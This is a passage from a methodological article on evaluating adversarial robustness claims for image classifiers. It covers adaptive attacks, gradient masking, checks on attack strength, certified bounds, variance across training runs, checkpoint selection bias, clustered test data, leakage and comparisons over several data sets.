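Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. The "k-winners-take-all" defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes in the input then make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. Croce and Hein tested a model with this defense that had reported 52.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Of AutoAttack's component attacks, the gradient-free Square Attack worked best and FAB had no effect. Tramèr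 and colleagues designed an attack for this defense that averages the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. It lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

More recent defenses have had similar problems. *DiffBreak* (2025) studies diffusion purification, in which a diffusion model removes noise from an image before classification. It attributes much of the apparent robustness of these defenses to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once. Purification is random, so an attacker can resubmit the same image and get a different result. Robustness collapsed when the tests used correct gradients and repeated submissions.

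Language models need different attacks because their attackers change words, usually without a limit ε on the size of the change. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-attacked twelve defenses against people who try to talk a model into forbidden behavior or hide instructions in the text it reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses.

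### Checking the attack itself

A team can check for a weak attack before anyone else re-attacks its model, most simply by giving the attack more steps. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack's success rate does not increase. For white-box attacks at 8/255, they expect convergence within about 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a sensible threat model would not limit the attacker to a small number of steps.

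Restarts also matter, because PGD can fail from one starting point and succeed from another. Tramèr and colleagues show how much these settings can affect measured robustness in their test of Ensemble Diversity, a defense that trains several networks to make different errors. Its developers had run PGD for only ten steps, at a budget of ε = 0.01.

| Change to the attack, added to those above it | Accuracy left |
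|---|---|
| None (as in the original paper) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a team that checked only the number of steps would have stopped at 10%. Removing the last few points required a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original. The developers had run several close variants of PGD, which are a poor substitute for this kind of attack.

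Another check is to enlarge the budget until the attack must succeed. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain gray, so no model can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is broken. A defense based on error-correcting codes had nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget, where guessing gives 10%. Tramèr and colleagues saw this as a sign of gradient masking, although the defense's developers had taken the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against it. After Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable calculation from the implementation and strengthened the attack in other ways, accuracy at ε = 0.031 dropped from the reported 57% to below 5%.

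The team should also compare attacks that ought to differ in strength. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box attack because it uses more information about the model. One of Croce and Hein's models kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 35.82% under the black-box Square Attack. The gradient attack was failing, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced the model's accuracy to 0.00%. Carlini and colleagues suggest making this comparison image by image, since an average can hide images that only the weaker attack breaks.

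This check can show that an attack is weak without showing that the defense is weak. On handwritten digits, for example, Square Attack also did better than the gradient attacks against a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The check is also less useful for randomized defenses, because existing gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against them. For these defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the cause, and the attack probably contains an error.

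All of these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing an attack on a problem with a known answer. Their binarization test works on one image at a time:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, but stop before the last layer.
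3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner copies from the edge copies without error.
4. Attack this modified network with the original attack.

The edge copies are within the budget, and the new network gives them a different label from the original image, so adversarial examples exist. An attack that can't find any is too weak to support a claim about the real defense. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random perturbations, because if random guessing can pass the test, passing it is not evidence that the attack is strong.

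Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses whose original evaluations were too weak, and it flagged eleven. One of the eleven, from 2021, had reported 60.15% accuracy, and nobody had broken it yet. The attack in its original evaluation found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified networks. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After correcting this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, they measured at most 1% accuracy.

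The test missed two cases. In one, the evaluation used a sound attack incorrectly. It pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the prediction. The modified networks never start with an error, so the bug didn't affect them. In the other, the test was too easy, since random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time.

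A poor evaluation can therefore pass the test. An evaluation that fails it provides no evidence that the defense works, though the defense may still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test. They were strong enough to refute the original claims, but a better attack might lower the accuracy further.

The attack software is another source of error. *AttackBench* (2025) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks under a common query limit, and only a few consistently outperformed the rest. Bugs prevented some of the others from finding better perturbations or from running at all. A paper that reports a "PGD" attack should therefore name the implementation and its settings.

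### Can any number of attacks be enough?

Defense researchers could reply that this standard is impossible to meet, because however many attacks a model withstands, someone may later find a better one. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

The reply is correct about proof, but a claim can have good evidence without proof. A failed attack is more informative when it had a real chance of success, so tailored attacks and tests with known answers are stronger evidence than a long table of standard attacks. Attacks by people other than the developers also strengthen the evidence. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, and they encourage developers to release their code and trained models so that others can test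 them. Researchers have attacked the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 for years, and its accuracy has changed by only a few points. The invented team's model has faced one attack, by its own developers.

A definite answer requires a certified lower bound on accuracy, which comes from proving mathematically that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. The worst-case accuracy lies between this bound and the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein report both figures for the handwritten-digit network mentioned above, at ε = 0.3. The certified bound is 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so even a perfect attack could lower the measured accuracy by only 0.64 percentage points.

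Guaranteeing a gain requires a proof only for the defended model. An attack is enough for the undefended model, because the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. Suppose, in another invented variant, that the defense withstands the stronger attack and a verification method certifies 500 of the 1,280 images (39.1%). The undefended model gets at most 90 right (7.0%). The worst-case gain on these images is then at least 410 images, or 32 points, and no future attack within the threat model can push it below that. The main remaining uncertainty about the gain on the wider population is sampling error, which a larger test set would reduce.

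Developers usually have to design a network with certification in mind, and the bound may still be very low. If the method could certify only 150 images in the invented variant, the guaranteed gain would be 4.7 points, even if the true gain were much larger. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that provable defenses could not yet compete with the measured accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large budgets, and Zimmermann and colleagues said the same in 2022.

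Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof covers specific images and does not directly guarantee robustness on any others. It also covers only the stated perturbations, so a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per color value does not guarantee robustness to rotations of the picture.

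## Would the gain survive another training run?

A stronger attack and a certificate each apply to one particular network, and McNemar's test compares two fixed sets of weights. The invented team's paper makes a broader claim because it proposes a method, and anyone who uses that method will train a new network with different weights. Even if the 40-point gain had withstood every attack, it could still depend on a lucky training run, which is why Dietterich recommended repeated training for researchers with enough computing power.

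### Three sources of randomness

Training results vary between runs because the initial weights, the order of the training images, and usually the crops and flips applied to them (augmentation) are random. PGD's random starting points are a second source of variation, and the randomness in a randomized defense is a third. Measuring the variation from each source requires a different kind of repetition.

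| Source | What to repeat | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train both models again with new seeds, then attack the new pair | The method and the test images |
| The attack's random starts | Run the attack again from new starting points | Both models' weights |
| A randomized defense | Classify each attacked image again | The weights and the attacked images |

The team should average its results over training runs, because a user who trains the defense gets one run at random. Averaging over attack starts would be a mistake, since an attacker keeps whichever start works, and adding seeds would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy against a weak attack. If each start has an independent 10% chance of breaking a certain image, averaging over 20 starts scores that image as 90% correct, but an attacker who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of breaking it.

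For a randomized defense, the right summary depends on the threat model. Suppose the model labels a certain attacked image correctly 80% of the time. An attacker fails 80% of the time if allowed one submission, but only 33% of the time if allowed five. *Auto-ART* identifies using too few random draws as a recurring fault in robustness evaluations and proposes at least 50. For a single image, 50 draws estimate the chance of a correct answer with a standard error of at most about seven percentage points. These draws are separate from those an attack averages over while searching for a perturbation.

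### Five invented training runs

Suppose the hypothetical team trains both models five times and runs the same attack on the same 1,280 images each time. It reports the first run in its abstract.

| Run | b | c | Gain | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 540 | 40 points | 462 |
| 2 | 28 | 514 | 38 points | 436 |
| 3 | 28 | 578 | 43 points | 499 |
| 4 | 28 | 182 | 12 points | 113 |
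| 5 | 28 | 553 | 41 points | 474 |

The gain is highly significant in every run. Even in the fourth, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ and the 95% interval is 9.9 to 14.2 points, far below the first run's interval, which starts at 37.1. Both intervals are correct for the networks they describe, but they don't show what gain the next training run will produce.

To estimate the method's gain, the team should treat each run as one observation. The mean of the five gains is 34.8 points and their standard deviation is 12.9, so the standard error of the mean is 12.9/√5, or 5.8 points. Five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 from the t distribution instead of 1.96 and runs from about 19 to 51 points.

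The method still works on average. A t-test of the five gains against zero gives a p-value of about 0.004, far larger than any of the five McNemar p-values. But the interval is more than five times as wide as the one for the first run.

The t-interval also assumes that gains are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when four lie between 38 and 43 and one is 12. The interval's upper end, 51, is higher than any gain the team measured. Without the fourth run, the interval would be 37 to 44 points, but the team can't drop a run just because its result is disappointing. It would need an independent reason, such as a hardware fault, and preferably a rule set in advance. Readers learn more from seeing all five gains than from the interval, because they can see that the defense usually gains about 40 points and sometimes fails. The failure rate is very uncertain, since one failure in five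 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

### Why five runs are not 6,400 samples

Adding up the five tables and treating them as 6,400 pairs would overstate the precision of the gain. The gain would still be 34.8 points, but McNemar's statistic would rise to about 1,978 and the 95% interval would shrink to 33.5 to 36.1 points, a range that contains none of the five measured gains.

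The calculation assumes 6,400 independent outcomes, but the same 1,280 images appear five times, as they would if the team pooled five attacks. The outcomes within a run also depend on each other, because all 1,280 come from the same trained networks. Whatever went wrong in the fourth run lowered the results on hundreds of images at once.

A correct formula has to keep runs and images apart. Let R be the number of runs and n the number of images, with every run tested on the same images. Then

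$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean gain})=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Rn}$$

Here σ_R² is the variance of the true gain between training runs. Each image scores +1, 0 or −1 in each run, as before, and σ_I² is the variance between images in their average score over many runs. The last term, σ_E², covers the remaining variation, such as when one network happens to get an image wrong.

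More images reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. In the example, the variance of the five gains is 166 squared points, and the choice of images can explain at most 2 of those. The standard deviation between training runs, σ_R, is therefore about 12.8 points. Unlimited test images would lower the standard error of the mean gain only from at most about 5.9 points to 5.7. Ten training runs with the same spread would lower it to about 4.

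The t-interval leaves out the second term because all five runs use the same images. It therefore describes the method's average gain on these 1,280 images only. Allowing for a new set of images would widen the interval by at most about half a point on each side.

### How much real training runs differ

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the sources of variation on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and two language tasks, by changing one source at a time and training with 200 different seeds. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random initialization generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training images and the search for good hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) each caused about as much variance as initialization.

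Repeating only the initialization therefore misses much of the variation. Runs that share their data and settings are correlated, and Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for what this costs. If V is the variance of one run's result and ρ the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average over k runs is

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As k grows, the first term disappears but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, averaging a hundred runs is about as precise as averaging two independent ones. Similarly, in the experiments, averaging over many initializations was never better than averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. Also varying the data, order and augmentation was much better, though on some tasks it still only matched two such runs.

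These experiments used ordinary training. For adversarial training, *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) reports spreads of 0.20 to 0.27 points over repeated trials. The paper measured accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for twelve training methods, all using the same small network design. If these figures are standard deviations across training runs, the invented example is extreme, because its spread is dozens of times as large.

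With a spread of 0.25 points per model, training randomness would hardly affect the team's original result. The difference between two models would vary by about 0.35 points from run to run. Combining this with the 1.49-point standard error from the images gives a standard error of 1.53 points, and the interval is still 37 to 43 points.

The team can't assume that its own defense is this stable, however. The twelve methods are all variants of well-studied adversarial training, and other procedures may be less stable. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that within a single run, accuracy under attack varied over the last five passes through the training data by about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by almost 9 points on ImageNet. They also report that it could "vary wildly" late in training when they added unlabeled images to the training set.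 In such cases, the result depends heavily on when the developers stop training.

### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images

Developers save copies of a network's weights during training, called checkpoints, and must choose one to report. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any, but in adversarial training it is often worse than an earlier one. Rice and colleagues show this by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first planned reduction of the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The network kept improving on attacked training images while it got worse on attacked test images, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting.

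This 8.2-point difference can create a false gain. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under PGD, 8 points higher than the final checkpoint of ordinary PGD training. But the TRADES figure came from an earlier checkpoint, chosen for its accuracy on the test set. When Rice and colleagues chose the PGD training checkpoint the same way, it scored 56.8%, so the apparent advantage of TRADES disappeared. In their own reproduction, TRADES also fell from 55.9% at its best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. The 8-point difference would have been highly significant in McNemar's test on the two sets of weights, but the test would not have shown that the stopping time caused it.

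Most of the 8.2 points is a real difference between checkpoints, so stopping early is good practice. But using the test images to decide when to stop biases the reported accuracy upward. Each checkpoint's measured accuracy contains some sampling error, and picking the highest favors checkpoints whose error happens to be positive.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% under attack. On 1,280 images, each measurement has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 52.6% on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the selected checkpoint's score is usually inflated by less. The team can avoid this inflation by choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images and using the test images once. It also has to apply the same stopping rule to every model it compares.

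Zhang, Backes and Zhang report both the last checkpoint and the best one, chosen by test accuracy, so readers can at least see the difference. For standard adversarial training on their smaller network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.66% at the last checkpoint and 45.71% at the best. The same bias arises when a team trains five networks and reports the one with the highest test accuracy. In the invented example, the reported gain would be 43 points, while the average gain is 34.8.

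### What published tests over runs compare

A test of whether a method works needs one result per training run. Papers that go beyond a single comparison often use a different unit of analysis, so readers have to check what each result represents.

Zhang, Backes and Zhang use a t-test to support their method, which trains on adversarial examples that the network classifies less confidently. The test compares 12 accuracies without the method to 12 with it and gives t = 2.141, just above the significance threshold of 2.074. The 12 values come from the last and best checkpoints of six existing training methods, not from 12 seeds, and each is an average over repeated trials. Two checkpoints from the same training method are not independent, and the test also doesn't pair each method with its improved version.

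Correcting both problems strengthens the result. If we average the two checkpoints and compare each of the six methods with its own improved version, the mean gain is 1.1 points (t = 3.2, p ≈ 0.02). Five methods gain between 0.4 and 1.0 points, and the sixth gains 2.8. This is evidence that the technique helps across several kinds of adversarial training, which may be more useful than knowing that it helps across seeds. However, the six methods share components, so they are not fully independent.

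*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tests over ten seeds. It proposes the adversarial hypervolume, a measure of how well a model keeps its confidence in the right label as the perturbation budget grows. It compares models with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the results of two models together and checks whether one model's results tend to rank higher. But both rival models are single networks downloaded from RobustBench. Since they were not retrained for each seed, their ten results can reflect only randomness in the evaluation. The paper doesn't make clear whether Guo and colleagues retrained their own network for each seed.

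The evaluation alone can shift a result noticeably. One of the downloaded networks has an accuracy of 74.90% in the main results and an average of 74.43% over the ten seeds. The two rivals do significantly better than Guo and colleagues' network on one measure, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. They average 57.32% and 57.47%, compared with 55.36% for Guo and colleagues' network, and the p-value is 0.0002 for each comparison. With ten results per model, the usual approximation gives a p-value of about that size whenever every result for one model beats every result for the other, whether the gap is two points or twenty.

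Rank tests can also miss a gain when there are few runs. With five pairs, the signed-rank test, a related test for paired results, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so the invented team's gains would be nonsignificant even though all five are positive. The t-test can detect the gain, but only by assuming normality, which is doubtful.

A third paper, *RobMedNAS* (2024), repeats the training but doesn't test the results for statistical significance. It searches for network designs that stay accurate under attack when they convert MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the best design from 11 random initializations, and separately on eight versions of the training data with a fixed seed. This separates variation due to initialization from variation due to training data, which most papers mix together. They conclude that initialization is "critical to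 overall model performance", but that their design is still more robust on average than a standard one.

They present the 11 results in a graph but report no statistical test on them, and their Wilcoxon signed-rank tests compare designs. The main results are also open to selection bias, because they ran each search method 15 times and reported the design that was most robust on the test set. Repeating the initialization partly addresses this, since a lucky set of weights would not recur 11 times, but it can't remove the bias from choosing the design on the same seven test patients. They also tested only one attack, FGSM.

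### When retraining costs too much

Many teams can't afford to train a large model five times, and repeating the training for an error bar is hard to justify for a network as large as the RobustBench leader. A team can instead repeat only part of the process, searching for hyperparameters once and reusing the settings in every run. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, a hundred results took 21 hours this way, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was repeated for each result. Their models were small, so the hours don't carry over to a large defense, but searching only once can still save time.

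A team can also repeat the training on a smaller version of its model, as long as it says that the spread may differ at full size. Even two full runs are informative. For example, gains of 40 and 38 points give a t-interval from about 26 to 52, which is wide but far from zero.

However, a few runs can miss an occasional failure. If the invented team had stopped after three runs, its interval would have been 34 to 47 points, well above the 12-point gain in the fourth run. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and five runs will all succeed about a third of the time. Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs than estimating a typical gain.

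Whether a single run is enough also depends on the size of the claimed gain. With a spread of 0.25 points per model, a 40-point gain is more than 100 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. The typical gap of 0.7 points between neighbors in RobustBench's top ten is only about twice that standard deviation. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons based on one run per method, accepting a new method if its gain exceeded a typical published improvement. This rule wrongly accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were meaningfully better. Repeated training is therefore most important for small improvements over a strong rival and for new defenses whose stability nobody has measured.

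A team that has trained each network only once can claim that its defended network is more accurate under the tested attack than its undefended one. Whether another training run would have failed doesn't matter to a company that downloads the published weights, but someone who plans to train the defense on their own data needs the results of several runs. With only one run, the team should release the weights and attribute the gain in its abstract to "our trained network" instead of "our method".

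## Would the gain hold on other data?

Repeated training shows how much a gain depends on one lucky run, but the hypothetical team tested all five of its runs on the same 1,280 images. The gain could be different on other images, including the ones the team left out.

### Which 1,280 images?

The team used about an eighth of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A random draw would make them representative of the rest. The team should fix the seed for the draw in advance, so that it can't try several subsets and keep the one with the best result.

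An evaluation on 1,280 images may instead have stopped after ten batches of 128, a size often used for classifiers. Stopping there does no harm if the images are in random order. The CIFAR-10 test file mixes its ten classes, so its first ten batches are close to a random sample. But ImageNet's validation images are often stored in one folder per class, with 50 images in each. If they are read in that order, the first 1,280 come from only 26 of the 1,000 classes, and accuracy is measured only on those classes.

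Some researchers test only images that a model classifies correctly before the attack. The table shows the invented example under three such filters. In the clean results given earlier, the undefended model was right on 1,216 unmodified images, the defended model on 1,178, and both on 1,152. The table is based on those counts and on the assumption that any image either model gets right under attack, both get right without it.

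| Images kept | Number | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,280 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0 points |
| Undefended model right before the attack | 1,216 | 10.5% | 52.6% | 42.1 points |
| Both models right before the attack | 1,152 | 11.1% | 55.6% | 44.4 points |
| Attack turned the undefended model from right to wrong | 1,088 | 0.0% | 49.6% | 49.6 points |

The models and the attack are the same in every row. The third row also conceals any loss of clean accuracy from the defense, because both models have 100% clean accuracy on those images. The last filter is the most misleading because the undefended model gets every remaining image wrong, so b is zero by construction and McNemar's test can only favor the defense. Even a second undefended network would appear more robust if it made slightly different mistakes.

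Filtering can be reasonable for other purposes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a "clean-correct subset" to test whether attacks transfer between defenses that purify images. If the model gets an image wrong before the attack, we can't use that image to tell whether the attack worked. But the resulting percentage is not robust accuracy, and papers that report it should include the number of images removed by the filter.

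### Twenty slices from one patient

Suppose the 1,280 images are brain scan slices, 20 from each of 64 patients, and b and c are still 28 and 540. The ±2.9-point interval assumes that the slices are independent. But slices from one patient show the same anatomy on the same scanner, so if the defense fails on one, it will probably fail on its neighbors too.

The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of an average. As before, each image scores +1, 0 or −1. Let m be the number of images per patient, σ² the variance of a score, and ρ the correlation between the scores of two images from the same patient. The sum of one patient's scores has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², whereas m independent scores would give mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives

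$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 1,280 slices are then about as informative as 1,280/10.5 ≈ 122 independent images, and the interval widens by a factor of √10.5, to about ±9.5 points.

The same problem arises with frames from one video, or when a team runs ten attacks on 128 images and counts the results as 1,280 samples. The correlations in this table are invented.

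| Test set | Samples | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 patients, 20 slices each | 1,280 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 122 |
| 64 patients, 100 slices each | 6,400 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 127 |
| 128 patients, 10 slices each | 1,280 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 233 |
| 10 videos, 128 frames each | 1,280 | 0.9 | 115.3 | 11 |
| 128 images, 10 attacks each | 1,280 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 156 |

Doubling the number of patients nearly doubles the effective sample size, while taking five times as many slices from the same patients barely increases it. It is better to score each image by its worst result across the ten attacks, which leaves 128 samples, one per image.

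A gain of 40 points is still significant after the correction for the 64 patients, with an interval of about 30 to 50, but a small gain may not be. In the variant with b = 52 and c = 76, McNemar's statistic was 4.5 and p was 0.034. Dividing the statistic by a design effect of 10.5 gives 0.43, and p rises to about 0.51.

In practice, researchers don't know ρ and groups differ in size. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for language-model tests, handle both problems. If s_i is the score of image i and d the average score, the clustered standard error is

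$$SE_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(s_i-d)\Big)^2}$$

where g runs over the patients. Adding up a patient's deviations before squaring them lets shared errors accumulate instead of averaging out. A cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by simulation. It draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all the slices of each patient drawn, and recalculates the gain. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. Both methods need a fair number of patients, and with only ten or so they tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

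The correction can be large on real data. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) compared brain-tumor classifiers containing a simulated quantum circuit with otherwise similar ones containing an ordinary layer. In one comparison on 6,997 images, only the quantum version was right on 177 images and only the ordinary one on 182. Treating the images as independent would give an interval of about ±0.5 percentage points around the difference in accuracy. A cluster bootstrap over groups of related images gave about ±1.0, a design effect of nearly 4.

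In another comparison, the quantum version was 8.3 points less accurate, and McNemar's test gave p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴¹. The clustered interval ran from 4.1 to 12.7 points, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.0002. The difference is probably real by either calculation, but the p-value from McNemar's test greatly exaggerates the evidence for it.

### Leakage from the training data

Dependence within a test set makes the interval too narrow but doesn't bias the measured accuracy, whereas leakage does. Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the model during training, for instance because slices from the same patient are in both the training and test sets. The model can then recognize the patient instead of the disease, and correcting the standard error won't fix the result.

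Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect without any attacks. They trained three networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They ran the experiment once with all of a person's slices on the same side of the split, and once with the slices divided at random, so that most people appeared on both sides.

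| Data | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

Leakage added between 25 and 55 percentage points to accuracy on the real labels. For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis, so there was no disease to detect. The networks still scored about 95% with the leaky split, which they could do only by recognizing people. The inflation may differ in size for other networks, because these overfitted heavily, with close to 100% accuracy on the training images in most cases.

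The same mistake can have very different effects on different data. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found that leakage raised accuracy by 28 points on one set of brain recordings, 13 on another and 4 on a third.

Leakage can also be hard to find. Duong and colleagues examined a popular collection of brain scans whose curator had announced that the training and test sets no longer overlapped. Their first search found copies of 757 of the 1,600 test images in the training set. A second search, which also looked for mirrored and rotated copies, raised the number to 1,269, or 79%.

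Leakage does not necessarily cancel out when two models are compared on the same test data. When Duong and colleagues replaced their earlier split with one that also separated patients, a quantum network trained from scratch lost 5.2 points and its ordinary counterpart lost only 0.2. The earlier split had therefore understated the difference between them, showing about 3 points instead of 8.

Leakage could easily inflate a defense's gain because of robust overfitting. If the test set contains copies of training images, only the defended model has been trained on attacked versions of them.

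### Other sources, resolutions and networks

Even a clean random sample from CIFAR-10 represents only one collection of small images in ten classes, but gains may carry over to closely related data. Croce and colleagues tested models from RobustBench on several variations of CIFAR-10 and found a clear positive correlation between accuracy under attack on the original and on the variations. The correlation doesn't mean that a gain keeps its size, and it provides little evidence about larger images or different classes.

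A difference between models can disappear when the data come from another source, even if the task is the same. Duong and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish three types of brain tumor in scans from one collection. On new patients from that collection, the quantum version was 5.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one (interval 4.5 to 6.9). On tumors from other sources, it was 2.5 points more accurate, but the interval included zero (−1.4 to +6.4). The change of source alone, without any adversarial attack, reduced both versions' accuracy from over 80% to less than 40%, on a task where guessing gives 33%.

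In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on undefended networks and found that scans of 160 × 160 pixels were easier to attack than scans of 512 × 512. The linear argument of Goodfellow and his co-authors implies the reverse if the average weight stays the same, because the larger scans contain about ten times as many values. On the small scans, one network's accuracy under FGSM fell to about 63% when its training images had not been randomly flipped and rotated, while a network with a different design kept more than 87% accuracy when the attacks came from other models. The undefended baseline therefore changes with the resolution, the training data and the architecture, and any defense's gain over it may change too.

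*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) looks for such interactions on a larger scale, across six data sets, 40 pretrained networks, two forms of adversarial training and three ways of adapting a network to new data. The networks were trained only against perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They were also tested on perturbations under two other size limits and on ordinary disturbances such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

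TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training, and its advantage was significant in large networks. Networks that had already gone through adversarial training were the best starting point when computing power was limited, but networks with ordinary supervised pretraining overtook them when more was available. A team that tested only one network size or one amount of computing power could easily have recommended the wrong method for another user.

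Similar evidence comes from research on backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger in the training data that later makes the model misbehave. *SoK* (2025) reports that their success rate against the same defense varies considerably between data sets, and it recommends tuning and validating a defense on several.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which tests adversarial training for detectors of manipulated media, uses a design that could help the invented team find out why a gain shrinks on new data. The attacker and defender share both data set and architecture in one case, differ only in data set in another, differ only in architecture in a third, and differ in both in the last. If the team changed the data set and the network only together, it could not tell which had reduced the gain.

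### Comparing two models over several data sets

Once the team has results from several data sets, it needs a test that counts each data set as one observation. The standard reference is Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Demšar noticed that many otherwise excellent papers drew conclusions from a matrix of separate tests, such as McNemar's, on pairs of classifiers.

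An average gain across data sets can mislead because 10 points on a ten-class problem may not mean the same as 10 points on a thousand-class problem, and a single extreme result can dominate the average. A paired t-test has the same two weaknesses and, with fewer than about 30 data sets, also requires normally distributed differences. Demšar makes an exception for averages over closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from different hospitals.

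For two classifiers, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models on each data set.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the gains and, separately, those of the losses.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value for that number of data sets.

Suppose the invented defense gains 40, 35, 22, 18, 12, 9 and 4 points on seven data sets and loses 2 on an eighth. The loss is the smallest difference, so it has rank 1, and the smaller rank sum is 1. The critical value for eight data sets at the 5% level is 3, so the result is significant (p = 0.016). If the loss were 30 points, it would have rank 6 and the result would not be significant (p = 0.11), although the defense would still gain on seven of the eight data sets.

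As with the five training runs, five gains out of five are not significant, so the test needs at least six data sets. With six, the defense has to win on all of them (p = 0.031). The sign test, which only counts wins, has the same minimum. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

Counting only the data sets with a significant gain would be a mistake. Demšar imagines one algorithm beating another on all 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though chance could explain any one of these wins but hardly all 1,000.

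The test treats the data sets as independent, so six variations of CIFAR-10 would not count as six observations. Researchers also rarely choose data sets at random, and they may prefer ones on which their method works. As with a single data set, the team should report each gain and its interval beside the p-value.

Six data sets are a lot to ask of a team that barely has the resources for adversarial training on one. Results on two or three are still useful, but the team should present them as separate findings and limit its claim to those kinds of data.

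### Many tests, and when to correct for them

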